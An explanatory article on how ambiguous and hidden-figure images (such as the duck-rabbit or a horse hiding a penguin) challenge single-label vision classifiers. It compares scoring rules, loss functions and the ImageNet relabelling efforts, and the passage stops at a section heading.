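# Hidden-figure and ambiguous images as tests of vision classifiers

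## What ambiguous and hidden-figure images are, and why they trouble a classifier

A hidden-figure image is a picture in which one object or shape sits inside another object or a scene, where viewers easily miss it. Researchers use such pictures to test vision classifiers, which are models that assign an image to one or more of a fixed list of classes. One shows a horse with a penguin hidden in its body, and which animal a viewer sees depends partly on which way they think the animal is looking. It belongs to a set of merged-animal drawings that Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) generated with ChatGPT and labelled with both animals for *Do you see what I see?*

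Both "horse" and "penguin" are correct labels for this picture. A person can give both, but a classifier that must return a single class has to drop one, and whoever scores the answer has to decide whether to count the one it returns as correct. The horse is the host, the object most viewers see first, and the penguin is the hidden object. Hidden figures overlap with a wider group, ambiguous images, for which at least two labels are correct.

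### Four ways for a picture to have two labels

The duck-rabbit is probably the best-known ambiguous image. The same lines make a duck looking left and a rabbit looking right, with the duck's bill serving as the rabbit's ears. Wiseman and Watt (2025) report in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?* that an unknown artist engraved it in Germany in 1892 and that the psychologist Joseph Jastrow later made it popular. Psychologists call such pictures reversible or bistable figures, because people usually see the two readings one at a time and can switch between them. *Analysis of Top-Down Perceptual Modulation Considering Eye Fixations Made on a Bistable Logo*, an eye-tracking study, distinguishes reversals of figure and ground (Rubin's vase, which is also two faces in profile), of perspective (the Necker cube, a wire cube seen from above or below) and of meaning (a drawing that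 shows either a young woman or an old one). The duck-rabbit is a problem for a classifier because ducks and rabbits are different classes, while both readings of a Necker cube get the same label if the classifier has only one entry for cubes.

In the horse-and-penguin drawing, one object is embedded in another. The two animals share some lines, but each has its own combination of eye position and direction of gaze, and a patient viewer can trace the penguin and still have a horse left. In the duck-rabbit, removing the duck would also remove the rabbit. The Toblerone logo, a mountain with a bear in it, is a familiar commercial example of an embedded figure. The boundary between embedded and reversible figures is loose, though, and the eye-tracking study just mentioned used the Toblerone logo as a bistable image.

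A shape can also come from the layout of a whole scene. In a picture of a village, for example, ordinary roofs, trees and a winding road can together form a face, though no single object is the face. The face tends to get clearer when the viewer steps back or squints, while the houses get harder to make out. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, treat stylised pictures that resemble pareidolia (the experience of seeing faces in clouds or rock) as related to bistable images but distinct from them. For them, a bistable image supports incompatible readings, whereas a village can be a village and still form a face.

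The last and simplest case is two separate objects side by side. It is very common in ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers have trained and compared classifiers for over a decade. One ImageNet photograph is labelled only "computer mouse". When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled it in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they listed the mouse along with a space bar, a desk, a hooded sweatshirt, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade. Cutting the photograph apart would resolve the ambiguity, because each object has its own patch, but cutting would help much less with the penguin and not at all with the duck-rabbit.

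Two other kinds of difficult image look similar and should be kept apart from these. One is the degraded image, which supports no label well. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, showed people discs of visual noise for about a third of a second, half of them with a faint digit inside, and asked whether a digit was there. That is a hard question with one correct answer. The other is a dispute about what a word covers. Volkov and colleagues' annotators kept running into questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. Everyone agrees on what the photograph shows, and a better definition would settle the matter. (The line is not perfectly clean. A woollen cardigan is correctly both "cardigan" and "wool", with no second object and nothing to dispute.)

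### One label per image

A standard classifier learns from images that each come with one label. For every image it computes a score for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives it as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

where $o_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. No probability is negative and together they add up to one, so a class can gain only what other classes lose.

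If "horse" and "penguin" both score 5 and every other class scores far lower, the two classes each get a probability of about 0.5. If the penguin's score then rises to 6 while the horse's stays at 5, the penguin's probability rises to 0.73 and the horse's falls to 0.27, even though the evidence for a horse is unchanged. A low probability for "horse" may therefore mean only that another class scored higher, not that the model found little sign of a horse. The classifier's single answer is the class with the highest probability, so it is "penguin" whether the split is 0.501 to 0.499 or 0.99 to 0.01.

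Training builds the same competition into the model. The usual penalty for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the image's label. If a picture contains both a horse and a penguin but is labeled "horse", the penalty reaches zero only when "horse" has a probability of one and every other label has zero. Each training step on that picture therefore raises the score for "horse" and lowers the score for "penguin", even though "penguin" is also correct. The step lowers the "penguin" score more when the model gave "penguin" a higher probability.

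A designer can avoid this by giving every class its own yes-or-no output, so that "horse" and "penguin" can both come close to one. But training such a model properly requires labels that list everything in each image, which ImageNet's original labels do not. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph, and often does not match the most prominent object in it. They found that a third of ImageNet's validation images, the ones researchers use for testing, should have more than one label.

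Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested what a model learns when the label names only one of several things in an image. Each image contained three to five geometric symbols from a set of 20, and the training label named one of them, picked at random. Two networks trained from scratch on these images reached about 26% accuracy, the best any model could do. A model that always names a symbol in the image, but can't know which one the label picked, will be right one time in three, four or five depending on the image, which averages out at 26.1%. Karjauv also looked at the networks' predictions region by region and found that up to 94% of those on the symbols named a symbol that was really in the image, so the networks had learned the symbols despite their low accuracy against the labels.

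Karjauv could look region by region because of how most modern classifiers reach their answer. They divide the image into a coarse grid, compute a list of features for each cell, average the features over all cells, and score the average. When the scoring step is linear, this comes to the same thing as scoring every cell separately and averaging the scores:

$$o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} o^{(n)}$$

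with $o^{(n)}$ the class scores of cell $n$. An object that fills most of the picture thus gets a say in most of the cells. If a small penguin dominates five cells of a seven-by-seven grid, the other 44 cells dilute it, and "horse" can win even though the penguin's cells point clearly to a penguin. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, Karjauv found the labelled class on top in at least one cell of the object's own region more than 90% of the time, for all five classifiers tested, while their whole-image answers were right for 78 to 85% of images. That comparison flatters the cells a bit, since a class needs to win just one of them. The cells are also not independent witnesses, because the network mixes information between neighbouring regions, or across the whole image in the type of network called a vision transformer. Still, a wrong or one-sided answer can clearly come from the averaging,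 with evidence for the other object intact inside the model.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models are less restricted to a fixed list of labels. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes two types. Contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the prototype, learn to place images and matching descriptions close together, so a tester can supply any set of descriptions and see which one is nearest to the image. Generative models pass the visual information into a language model, which writes text, so they can describe a horse with a penguin inside it instead of having to choose between the two.

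Testers often restrict generative models to a fixed set of labels too. Panagopoulou and colleagues gave the models an image with two candidate labels, and took the label whose text the model found more probable as its choice. This makes the result comparable to a classifier's, but the probability of a text depends on its words as well as on the image, so a rare word is at a disadvantage whatever the image shows. When the researchers replaced "beggar" with "panhandler" as one of the labels for a picture that also shows a face, the models' preference shifted strongly towards the face. A classifier doesn't have this problem because each of its labels is only a position on a list.

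Free text does not entirely remove the competition either. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a softmax over its vocabulary. After "I see a", the words "duck" and "rabbit" compete as two classes would. But if the model writes "duck", it can still continue with "and a rabbit".

### What people do with the same pictures

People do not split evenly either. Wiseman and Watt asked 300 people what they saw first in the duck-rabbit, and 213 answered a duck, 85 a rabbit and two neither. A model biased towards the duck therefore matches most of the people they asked.

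People often miss the second reading of an ambiguous figure. Rafetseder, Schuster and colleagues (2019) review earlier experiments in *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures task* and report that adults rarely reverse a figure they do not know is ambiguous. When told only that it is ambiguous, about half find the second reading. Young children often cannot switch even when they know both readings. Some hidden readings require the viewer to reinterpret the whole picture. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* discusses one such image, which looks like a parrot but is a woman in body paint. Once the viewer finds her, the woman becomes a stable second reading that competes with the parrot.

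Mathewson (2018), in *Duck Eats Rabbit*, found that many people shown two copies of the duck-rabbit side by side cannot see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, even with effort. The phrase "duck eats rabbit" helps them do so. Willis (2018), in *Research on optical illusion gives insight into how we perceive the world*, reports that about half of people need this prompt, and that "imagine a duck beside a rabbit" does not have the same effect because it does not specify which copy is which.

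The picture's orientation matters too. In *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016) briefly showed people 17 rotations of an ambiguous figure and found that the uncertainty of their responses changed gradually with the rotation. The season apparently matters as well. Wiseman and Watt cite a Swiss study in which people tended to see a rabbit around Easter and a duck in October.

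Where people look can itself affect which reading of an ambiguous figure they report. Hsu and Chen (2025), in *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, tracked people's eyes as they viewed the duck-rabbit and found that fixation patterns differed between the two readings, and that gaze moved to another region before a reversal. Wolf and colleagues also found that gaze moved before reversals, then tested whether it was the cause by having 24 people fixate a chosen spot while the picture flashed up. Across four reversible figures, the spot biased what people reported, but the effect was weak for the duck-rabbit and not statistically significant for the seal-donkey figure.

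In a separate task, Wolf and colleagues asked people to judge which of two moving dots was faster. People gave one answer more often when it earned a larger reward, but their eyes, which follow a dot at roughly the speed a person perceives, showed no such bias. The reward had changed what people reported, but apparently not what they saw. A model's answer is also a report, and the "panhandler" result shows that it can change while the image stays the same.

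### Shortcuts and preferences

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test, and that fails when conditions change. For their work with merged-animal drawings, Newen and colleagues drew arrows into some of the training pictures to mark where an animal was looking. If the arrow had pointed left in every picture labelled "badger", a classifier could have scored well by learning that a left-pointing arrow means a badger, without learning anything about badgers. Its score would then have collapsed on pictures where the arrow pointed the other way. Newen and colleagues varied the animals' gaze to prevent this.

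Natural photographs contain subtler cues to the objects in them. Karjauv blacked out the labelled object in ImageNet photographs and had classifiers score the remaining background cell by cell. In 25 to 38% of images, depending on the classifier, at least one background cell was still classified as the missing object. A single cell is a weak criterion, and it may not have changed the classifier's answer for the whole image, but the surroundings alone were evidently enough to suggest the object.

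Ambiguous images make this harder to interpret because the surroundings may also be a correct answer. For example, a photograph of a garden spider in its web fits two ImageNet classes, "garden spider" and "spider web". A classifier that labels an empty web "garden spider" has used a shortcut and is wrong, but one that answers "spider web" when the spider is present is correct, even though it may be relying on the same features of the web.

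The horse and the penguin raise the same difficulty. A classifier might answer "horse" because the horse covers more of the grid, because the training data held more horses, or because the model responds to hair-like texture wherever it occurs. Relying on texture would count as a shortcut if the task is to recognise animals by their form. Favouring the larger animal looks more like a preference of the kind people have. When Wiseman and Watt showed 300 participants a figure that is both a horse and a seal, 275 saw the horse first, and nobody would call that an error. Because the classifier's answer is "horse" in every case, the label alone does not show what evidence the model used, and a tester has to change or measure something else before calling the choice a shortcut.

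## How to score an answer when two labels are correct

Suppose a classifier gives one answer for each of $N$ pictures, and each picture contains a host and a hidden object. The classifier names the host on $n_A$ pictures and the hidden object on $n_B$, and is wrong on the rest. Most of the usual scores depend only on these counts, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Three hypothetical models illustrate the differences. Each classifies the same 100 pictures and gets 20 wrong. For the other 80, Model X always outputs the host's label, Model Y outputs the host's label for 40 and the hidden object's label for 40, and Model Z always outputs the hidden object's label.

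### One answer per picture

The simplest rule is to choose one label per picture in advance and count nothing else as correct. The result is designated-label accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}_A = \frac{n_A}{N} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Acc}_B = \frac{n_B}{N}$$

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy accepts only one label per image. So does the main score of *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a model no credit for describing only the scene around a hidden target. With the host as the target, X scores 80%, Y 40% and Z 0%. With the hidden object as the target, the order reverses. Scoring only the hidden object is fine if the task is to find hidden objects, since answering "horse" is then a failure. But single-label scoring makes little sense as a measure of general recognition, because X and Z give the same number of correct answers.

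Either-label accuracy accepts both labels:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{either}} = \frac{n_A + n_B}{N} = \text{Acc}_A + \text{Acc}_B$$

The two accuracies add because a single answer cannot name both objects, so no picture counts twice. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues scored classifiers this way against their corrected "ReaL" labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues also accepted the label of any object in the photograph. X, Y and Z all score 80%, but the score does not show that X and Z never give the same correct answer.

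The missing information is the preference share, the fraction of correct answers that name the host:

$$s_A = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

When an answer counts as correct if it matches either label, one score is the share of correct answers that match the first label. The share is 1 if all the correct answers match the first label, 0.5 if they are evenly split and 0 if they all match the second. (Researchers who study shape and texture call this share "shape bias".) The share ignores wrong answers, which is a serious weakness when there are many of them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that is right about one cue on 8% of images and about the other on 2% gets the same share, 0.8, as a model with 80% and 20%. On 100 images, the weaker model's share would be based on ten correct answers. The standard error, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$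 for a share $s$ of $n$ correct answers, would be about 0.13 for that model and 0.04 for the stronger one.

A share of 0.5 is also easy to misread. Y might be close to a coin toss on every picture, or it might name the host whenever the host fills more than half the frame and the hidden object otherwise. In the second case, Y's choice depends entirely on the host's size. To detect this, the tester has to compute the share separately for pictures with large and small hosts, or split the pictures by whatever other property might matter.

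The list of permitted answers also affects the score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose top three classes are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If the tester allows only "cat" and "dog", the recorded answer is "cat", though the model's real answer was "rabbit". They also report results for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using the standard images that combine one class's shape with another's texture. When every class was available, the networks on average named the shape's class on 4% of images and the texture's on 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Going by these averages, restricting the list raises the preference share for shape from 0.16 to 0.40, with no change to the images or the networks.

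For models that answer in words, the prompt can also affect which correct label they give. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a task in which the model is given all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has to pick the one that best describes the main object. A model that names the horse rather than the penguin is following that instruction, so a high preference share for hosts would be weak evidence about what it can see. The paper also includes multiple-choice tests with four options, but some versions can't measure a preference share because they offer only one of the original and corrected labels.

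### Reporting both labels

Both-label recovery is the share of pictures on which the model reports every correct label. If $n_{AB}$ is the number of pictures on which it reports both,

$$R_{\text{both}} = \frac{n_{AB}}{N}$$

Let $R_{\text{both}}$ be the share of pictures on which the answer includes both labels. For X, Y and Z it is zero, because one answer cannot contain two labels. If a model may name more than one object, adding the two accuracies counts some pictures twice, so we subtract $R_{\text{both}}$: $\text{Acc}_{\text{either}} = \text{Acc}_A + \text{Acc}_B - R_{\text{both}}$, where $\text{Acc}_A$ and $\text{Acc}_B$ are the shares of pictures on which the answer includes label A and label B.

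An ordinary classifier ranks all its classes, so a tester can look past the top one. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, take as many of the top-ranked classes as the image has correct labels, which means two for a horse with a penguin inside. If the hidden object comes second on 60 of the 80 pictures where X names the host, X has a both-label recovery of at least 60%, though its preference share is still 1. X evidently finds most of the hidden objects but ranks them below the host. There is reason to expect similar results from real classifiers, because Beyer and colleagues found that models' second and third predictions were much less accurate than their first but still far better than chance, even though the models had learned from one label per image.

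Partial credit needs some care. Anzaku and colleagues define a score that checks, for each class on the list, whether the model and the labels agree that it is present or absent, and then averages over all classes. With 1,000 classes, a model that got both animals wrong would disagree with the labels on only four of them and score 99.6%, because it would get credit for not seeing a teapot. (The best scores they report on one of their test sets, composites of up to nine objects, are between 67% and 75%. Their printed formula would put even a model that is always wrong above 98% there, so they must have computed something else, probably a version that leaves out the classes both sides agree are absent.)

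The natural way to test a model that writes text is to ask it to list everything in the picture. A low score could mean that the model tends to stop after one item, so the test needs a control. Takatsuki and colleagues asked a model to list every animal in images made to resemble the duck-rabbit, and it put at most about 10% of its probability on answers that named more than one. For a control image of a duck and a rabbit side by side, the figure was at least 98%, so a general tendency to stop after one animal does not explain the low score on the ambiguous images.

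### Distance from human answers

None of the scores so far compares the model with people. If $h_c$ is the share of people who answer $c$ for an image and $q_c$ is the probability the model gives to $c$, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(h \,\|\, q) = \sum_c h_c \ln \frac{h_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people gave. An alternative that is always finite is the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |h_c - q_c|$, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match.

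Suppose people name the host 80% of the time and the hidden object 20%. The three models' results, pooled over the 100 pictures, compare as follows.

| Score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated-label accuracy, host as target | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Designated-label accuracy, hidden object as target | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Either-label accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Preference share for the host | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
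| Both-label recovery from one answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation distance from people | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Divergence from people | infinite | 0.42 | infinite |

X is closest to people by one measure, but its divergence from them is infinite because it never names the hidden object. In practice, testers compute the divergence from softmax probabilities, which are never exactly zero, but a model that is very sure of the host still gets a large divergence. Pooling results across pictures can also hide differences. A model and people could both name the host 80% of the time overall but do so on quite different pictures, so a proper comparison goes picture by picture and needs many human answers for each.

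In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues used 1,103 small photographs from ten classes, with about 50 human answers for each photograph and disagreement about many of them. They trained the same kind of classifier twice, once on the majority label and once on the full distribution of human answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 78.5% and 78.1%, but the average divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.60 to 0.41. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports both kinds of score on photographs of the same type because a model can have high accuracy and still spread its probability very differently from people.

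The choice of reference answer can reverse a ranking of models. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares models by calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Models trained on majority labels did best when scored against the majority answer, but models trained on the distribution of human answers did best when scored against the answers of 100 people per item, because their uncertainty on items where people disagreed now counted as correct.

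The direction of the divergence also matters, because it sets the penalty for a model that gives no probability to an answer people gave. Suppose people split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 over three classes and the model puts everything on the first. The divergence is infinite in the direction above, but only $\ln(1/0.6)$, or about 0.51, with $h$ and $q$ swapped. Singh and colleagues therefore chose the right direction for ambiguous images, but they overstate the difference when they write that this model gives the smallest swapped divergence. In either direction, the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the model matches people exactly.

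The human distribution depends on the question people answered, whichever measure a tester uses. "What did you see first?" and "What is in the picture?" would give very different values of $h$ for a picture of a horse that hides a penguin.

### What a model can score without recognising anything

When two of $K$ classes are correct, a model that picks uniformly at random has an either-label accuracy of $2/K$, which is 0.2% for 1,000 classes and 20% for ten. Some of the tests of vision-language models described above list only the two correct labels. Either-label accuracy is then 100% whichever label the model picks, so only the preference share is informative.

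Uniform guessing is usually too weak a baseline, because real test sets contain more of some classes than others. A model that always answers "bird" is correct under either-label scoring whenever a picture contains a bird, as host or as hidden object. If 60 of 100 drawings contain a bird and there are ten classes, the model scores 60%, three times the guessing rate. One safeguard is to average the accuracies of the individual classes, as *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) does for photographs with several labels. If the 60 birds are all hosts, and the other 40 hosts belong to four other classes and hide no birds, the model scores 100% on bird hosts and 0% on each of the other four host classes, for an average of 20%.

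Always giving the same answer can also look like a preference for hosts. If the bird is the host in 45 of those 60 drawings and the hidden animal in the other 15, the model that always answers "bird" gets a host preference share of 0.75, even though it can't tell a host from a hidden animal. The share would be 0.5 if every animal in the test set appeared equally often in both roles.

For designated-label accuracy there is another useful baseline, the kind of ceiling that Karjauv's networks reached on the symbol images. A model that recognises everything but has to guess which label counts scores one half on two-label pictures, and on a mixed set

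$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|Y_i|}$$

where $|Y_i|$ is the number of correct labels for picture $i$. Beyer and colleagues call this the unbiased oracle. For ImageNet's "desktop computer" class, where most photographs also show a monitor and a keyboard, the oracle would get 29.9%, while two strong classifiers got 71.1%. A score above the oracle's means that something in the photographs allowed the models to guess which correct label ImageNet had used.

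### Softmax probabilities and independent outputs

Accepting every class with a softmax probability above 0.5 can never give two labels, because $p_A + p_B \le 1$. Even a perfect recogniser that splits its probability evenly between the two correct labels would report neither. A lower threshold, such as 0.3, would accept both.

Separate yes-or-no outputs, which *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) compares with softmax, do not have this limit. Each passes its class's score $o$ through the sigmoid function:

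$$\sigma(o) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-o}}$$

The sigmoid converts the earlier scores of 5 for "horse" and "penguin" to 0.993 each. If the score for "penguin" rises to 6, the value for "horse" is still 0.993.

Changing the output function does not help much if each training image is still labeled with only one object. If half of all horse-and-penguin pictures are labeled "horse" and the other half "penguin", the "horse" output is trained toward "yes" on half of them and "no" on the rest, so its best value is 0.5. The two outputs then split the probability much as they would under softmax. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) makes this argument about language models, where several next words can be equally right but each training sentence contains only one.

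Independent outputs can still improve accuracy. Beyer and colleagues trained a standard network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet once with softmax and once with independent sigmoid outputs. After 270 passes through the data, either-label accuracy was 82.9% with softmax and 83.9% with sigmoid. They scored only the top answer, so the gain does not show that the network got better at finding two objects.

### Training when both labels are known

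If the tester does know both labels, there are two obvious ways to train a softmax classifier on them. One is to penalise only the probability that falls outside the correct pair:

$$L_{\text{any}} = -\ln(p_A + p_B)$$

The other is to set a target of one half for each label and use the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L_{50/50} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_B$$

$L_{\text{any}}$ is zero whenever the two labels share all the probability, however it is split between them. $L_{50/50}$ equals $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(p_A p_B)$. The two probabilities sum to at most one, so their product is at most ¼, and the minimum loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, reached when each is one half. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the target plus the divergence between target and model, and the entropy of a 50/50 target is $\ln 2$. A loss of 0.69 therefore means a perfect fit, even though it looks like a poor training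 result.

| Horse | Penguin | Other classes | $L_{\text{any}}$ | $L_{50/50}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The last row puts a fifth of its probability on wrong classes, yet it scores better under $L_{50/50}$ than a 0.9 to 0.1 split between the two correct labels. Training with this loss therefore favors an even split over avoiding a moderate amount of error. That is desirable only if the 50/50 target is justified, which it may not be for a picture in which nearly everyone sees the same animal first.

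$L_{\text{any}}$ looks neutral about the split, but training with it isn't. Each step raises the score of a correct label $j$ in proportion to

$$p_j \cdot \frac{1 - (p_A + p_B)}{p_A + p_B}$$

so the label that is already ahead gets the larger push. With "horse" at 0.2 and "penguin" at 0.1, the horse's push is twice the penguin's, and the gap widens. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, proved that for a single-layer softmax model trained on one example, all the probability ends up on whichever correct label was ahead at the start. Real training sets contain other images that pull the scores about, so the result is less clean there. Still, a model trained with this loss could show a preference share near 1 for no better reason than its random starting weights. Training several copies from different starting points would expose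 this, since the preference would change from copy to copy.

Zombori and colleagues propose a replacement, which they call Libra-loss:

$$L_{\text{Libra}} = \ln(1 - p_A - p_B) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln p_A + \ln p_B)$$

In the single-layer case, it raises the total for the two labels without changing the ratio between them. It therefore preserves any initial imbalance, whereas the 50/50 target removes it.

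An image may have several listed labels because any of them is acceptable, or because only one is true and nobody recorded which. These cases look identical in the training data but need different scoring. A horse with a penguin inside is an example of the first, so either-label accuracy is appropriate. A blurred photograph that annotators could only narrow down to "horse or donkey" is an example of the second, and the tester needs the true label to score it.

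### Lists of labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing which fruit to name. The organisers of this yearly competition let each entry return five labels per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any one matched. A model that names the apple first can then still be marked correct if "strawberry" is among its other four labels. But as Tsipras and colleagues note, the rule also inflates scores on photographs with one object, where four of the five labels can be wrong.

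If a model can answer with a list of labels, it can raise its score by listing more of them, especially when there are few classes. With ten classes, five random labels include at least one of two correct ones 78% of the time, and both of them 22% of the time. A model that lists all ten scores 100% on either-label accuracy and on both-label recovery. Entrants to PASCAL VOC, an older object detection competition, did something similar. They often returned many low-confidence detections, which found more of the objects but also produced many false alarms.

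The remedy is to limit or penalize the length of the list. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) surveys the options, most of which balance the error rate (how often the list misses the true class) against the size of the list. The tester can cap every list at $k$ labels, or add a penalty $\lambda$ for each label. With the penalty, the best strategy is to list every class whose probability is at least $\lambda$. The tester can also cap the average length, which *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) studies under the name average-K. If the test set contains equal numbers of ambiguous and plain pictures, a cap of 1.5 labels on average lets a model give two labels for each ambiguous picture and one for each plain picture.

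All of these methods assume one true class per image, and the list expresses doubt about which it is. For hidden figures the list should mean "horse and penguin", not "horse or penguin", and it makes sense to score it against both labels. If $S$ is the model's list and $Y$ the correct set, the F1 score does this:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap Y|}{|S| + |Y|}$$

The F1 score is 1 for an answer that gives exactly the two correct labels, 0.67 for one that gives only the host, and 0.33 for one that gives all ten classes. A stricter tester can require an exact match, so that the last two answers score zero.

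### Which rule to use

To learn whether a model can find a hidden object, the tester should designate that object as the target and, if the model takes instructions, tell it to look for the object. Either-label accuracy is the right measure of whether the model recognises anything that is really there, and the preference share shows which of the two labels it tends to report. To support a claim that the model sees both objects, the tester should measure both-label recovery, limit how many labels the model can list, and include a control picture in which the two objects stand apart. Showing that the model sees as people do requires comparing its answers with the distribution of human answers for each picture.

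An either-label accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Readers also need to know how often each class appears, as host and as hidden object, to work out the score of the best constant answer, and they need the number of permitted classes to work out the guessing rate. To tell X from Z, they need the preference share and the number of correct answers it is based on. Newen and colleagues accepted either animal in their merged drawings and mention that they got the same results when they allowed only one, but they give no preference share. If they mean that the accuracies were equal, then by the sum above their classifiers almost never named the other animal, which would be a strong preference. If they mean only that the same training aids helped under both rules, the answers could have been split between the two animals in any proportion.

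## Photographs that turned out to have more than one correct label

ImageNet contains thousands of photographs with several correct labels, an unintended result of how its builders labelled them.

### How a photograph got its label

According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, ImageNet's builders took each class name and its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered them into image search engines. They also searched with broader terms added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and in other languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were then given a definition of the class and marked the photographs that contained an example of it. The instructions encouraged them to accept a photograph however cluttered it was. If a convincing majority accepted a photograph, it went into the collection under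 the class that the builders had searched for.

Nobody asked the workers what else each picture showed. One photograph labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit. If it had first turned up in a search for "screwdriver", that would probably be its label.

Annotators were also asked a leading question, whether a proposed class fitted the photograph. Beyer and colleagues cite a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". Both labels look acceptable until you learn that "school bus" and "feather boa" are classes too. ImageNet's builders checked 1,500 test photographs, found five errors and reported 99.7% precision, whereas Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the validation labels wrong. The leading question probably explains much of this difference, because ImageNet's builders apparently asked it again in their check, while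 Volkov and colleagues compared the proposed class with the alternatives, using revised class definitions.

One photograph labelled "acoustic guitar" shows a birthday cake in the shape of a guitar. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi, 2023) dismisses the label as a careless annotator's mistake. That seems too hasty, because the object has the outline of a guitar even though it is made of cake. ImageNet also has no class for birthday cakes, so a classifier that recognised the cake could not give that answer. Volkov and colleagues keep the label for such objects and mark them as "renditions", a category for toys, drawings and other imitations. They labelled a woollen cucumber both "cucumber" and "wool". All ten models they tested did worse on single-label photographs of renditions than on single-label photographs in general, by 9.8 percentage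 points for one ImageNet-trained network and 2.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Asking people again

Checking 50,000 validation photographs against 1,000 classes would take 50 million yes-or-no answers. To shorten the job, Beyer and colleagues used 19 classifiers to generate candidate labels. The candidates for each photograph, about 13 on average, were the original label, each classifier's top prediction, and any other class that a classifier scored unusually high. Five experts labelled 256 photographs as a reference, and the researchers then found six classifiers whose candidates covered 97.1% of the experts' labels with only 7.4 candidates per photograph.

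The researchers kept the original label without asking human raters when all six classifiers agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five raters judged each candidate label, seeing at most eight at a time. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if 95% sure it wasn't, and otherwise "maybe". A statistical method estimated each rater's error rates and combined the answers accordingly. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater's answer, because it might reflect expert knowledge from the website the photograph came from. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The researchers dropped the remaining 3,163 photographs, which had no label left.

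The ReaL score (for "reassessed labels") is the share of the remaining photographs for which a classifier's answer matches any of the correct labels. The original labels can be scored the same way, as if they were a classifier's answers.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original labels | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| BiT-L | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
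| The original labels | 100% | 90.0% |

Beyer and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of that drop occurs because ReaL scores are higher and have less room to rise, so the percentage of errors removed is a fairer measure. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, errors fell by 45% on the original labels and 54% on ReaL. Between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, they fell by 51% and 45%. Later progress did carry over less well to ReaL, but the change is milder than the drop from 0.86 to 0.51 suggests.

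The ranking of classifiers hardly changed. Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L shrank from 0.8 points to almost nothing, and a few closely ranked classifiers swapped places. But two classifiers now scored higher than the original labels. This means that when one of them disagreed with the original label and ReaL accepted only one of the two answers, it was more often the classifier's.

These results are from 2020. The method could have missed some second objects, because no rater looked for them in photographs where all six classifiers agreed with the original label.

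### How much depends on the question

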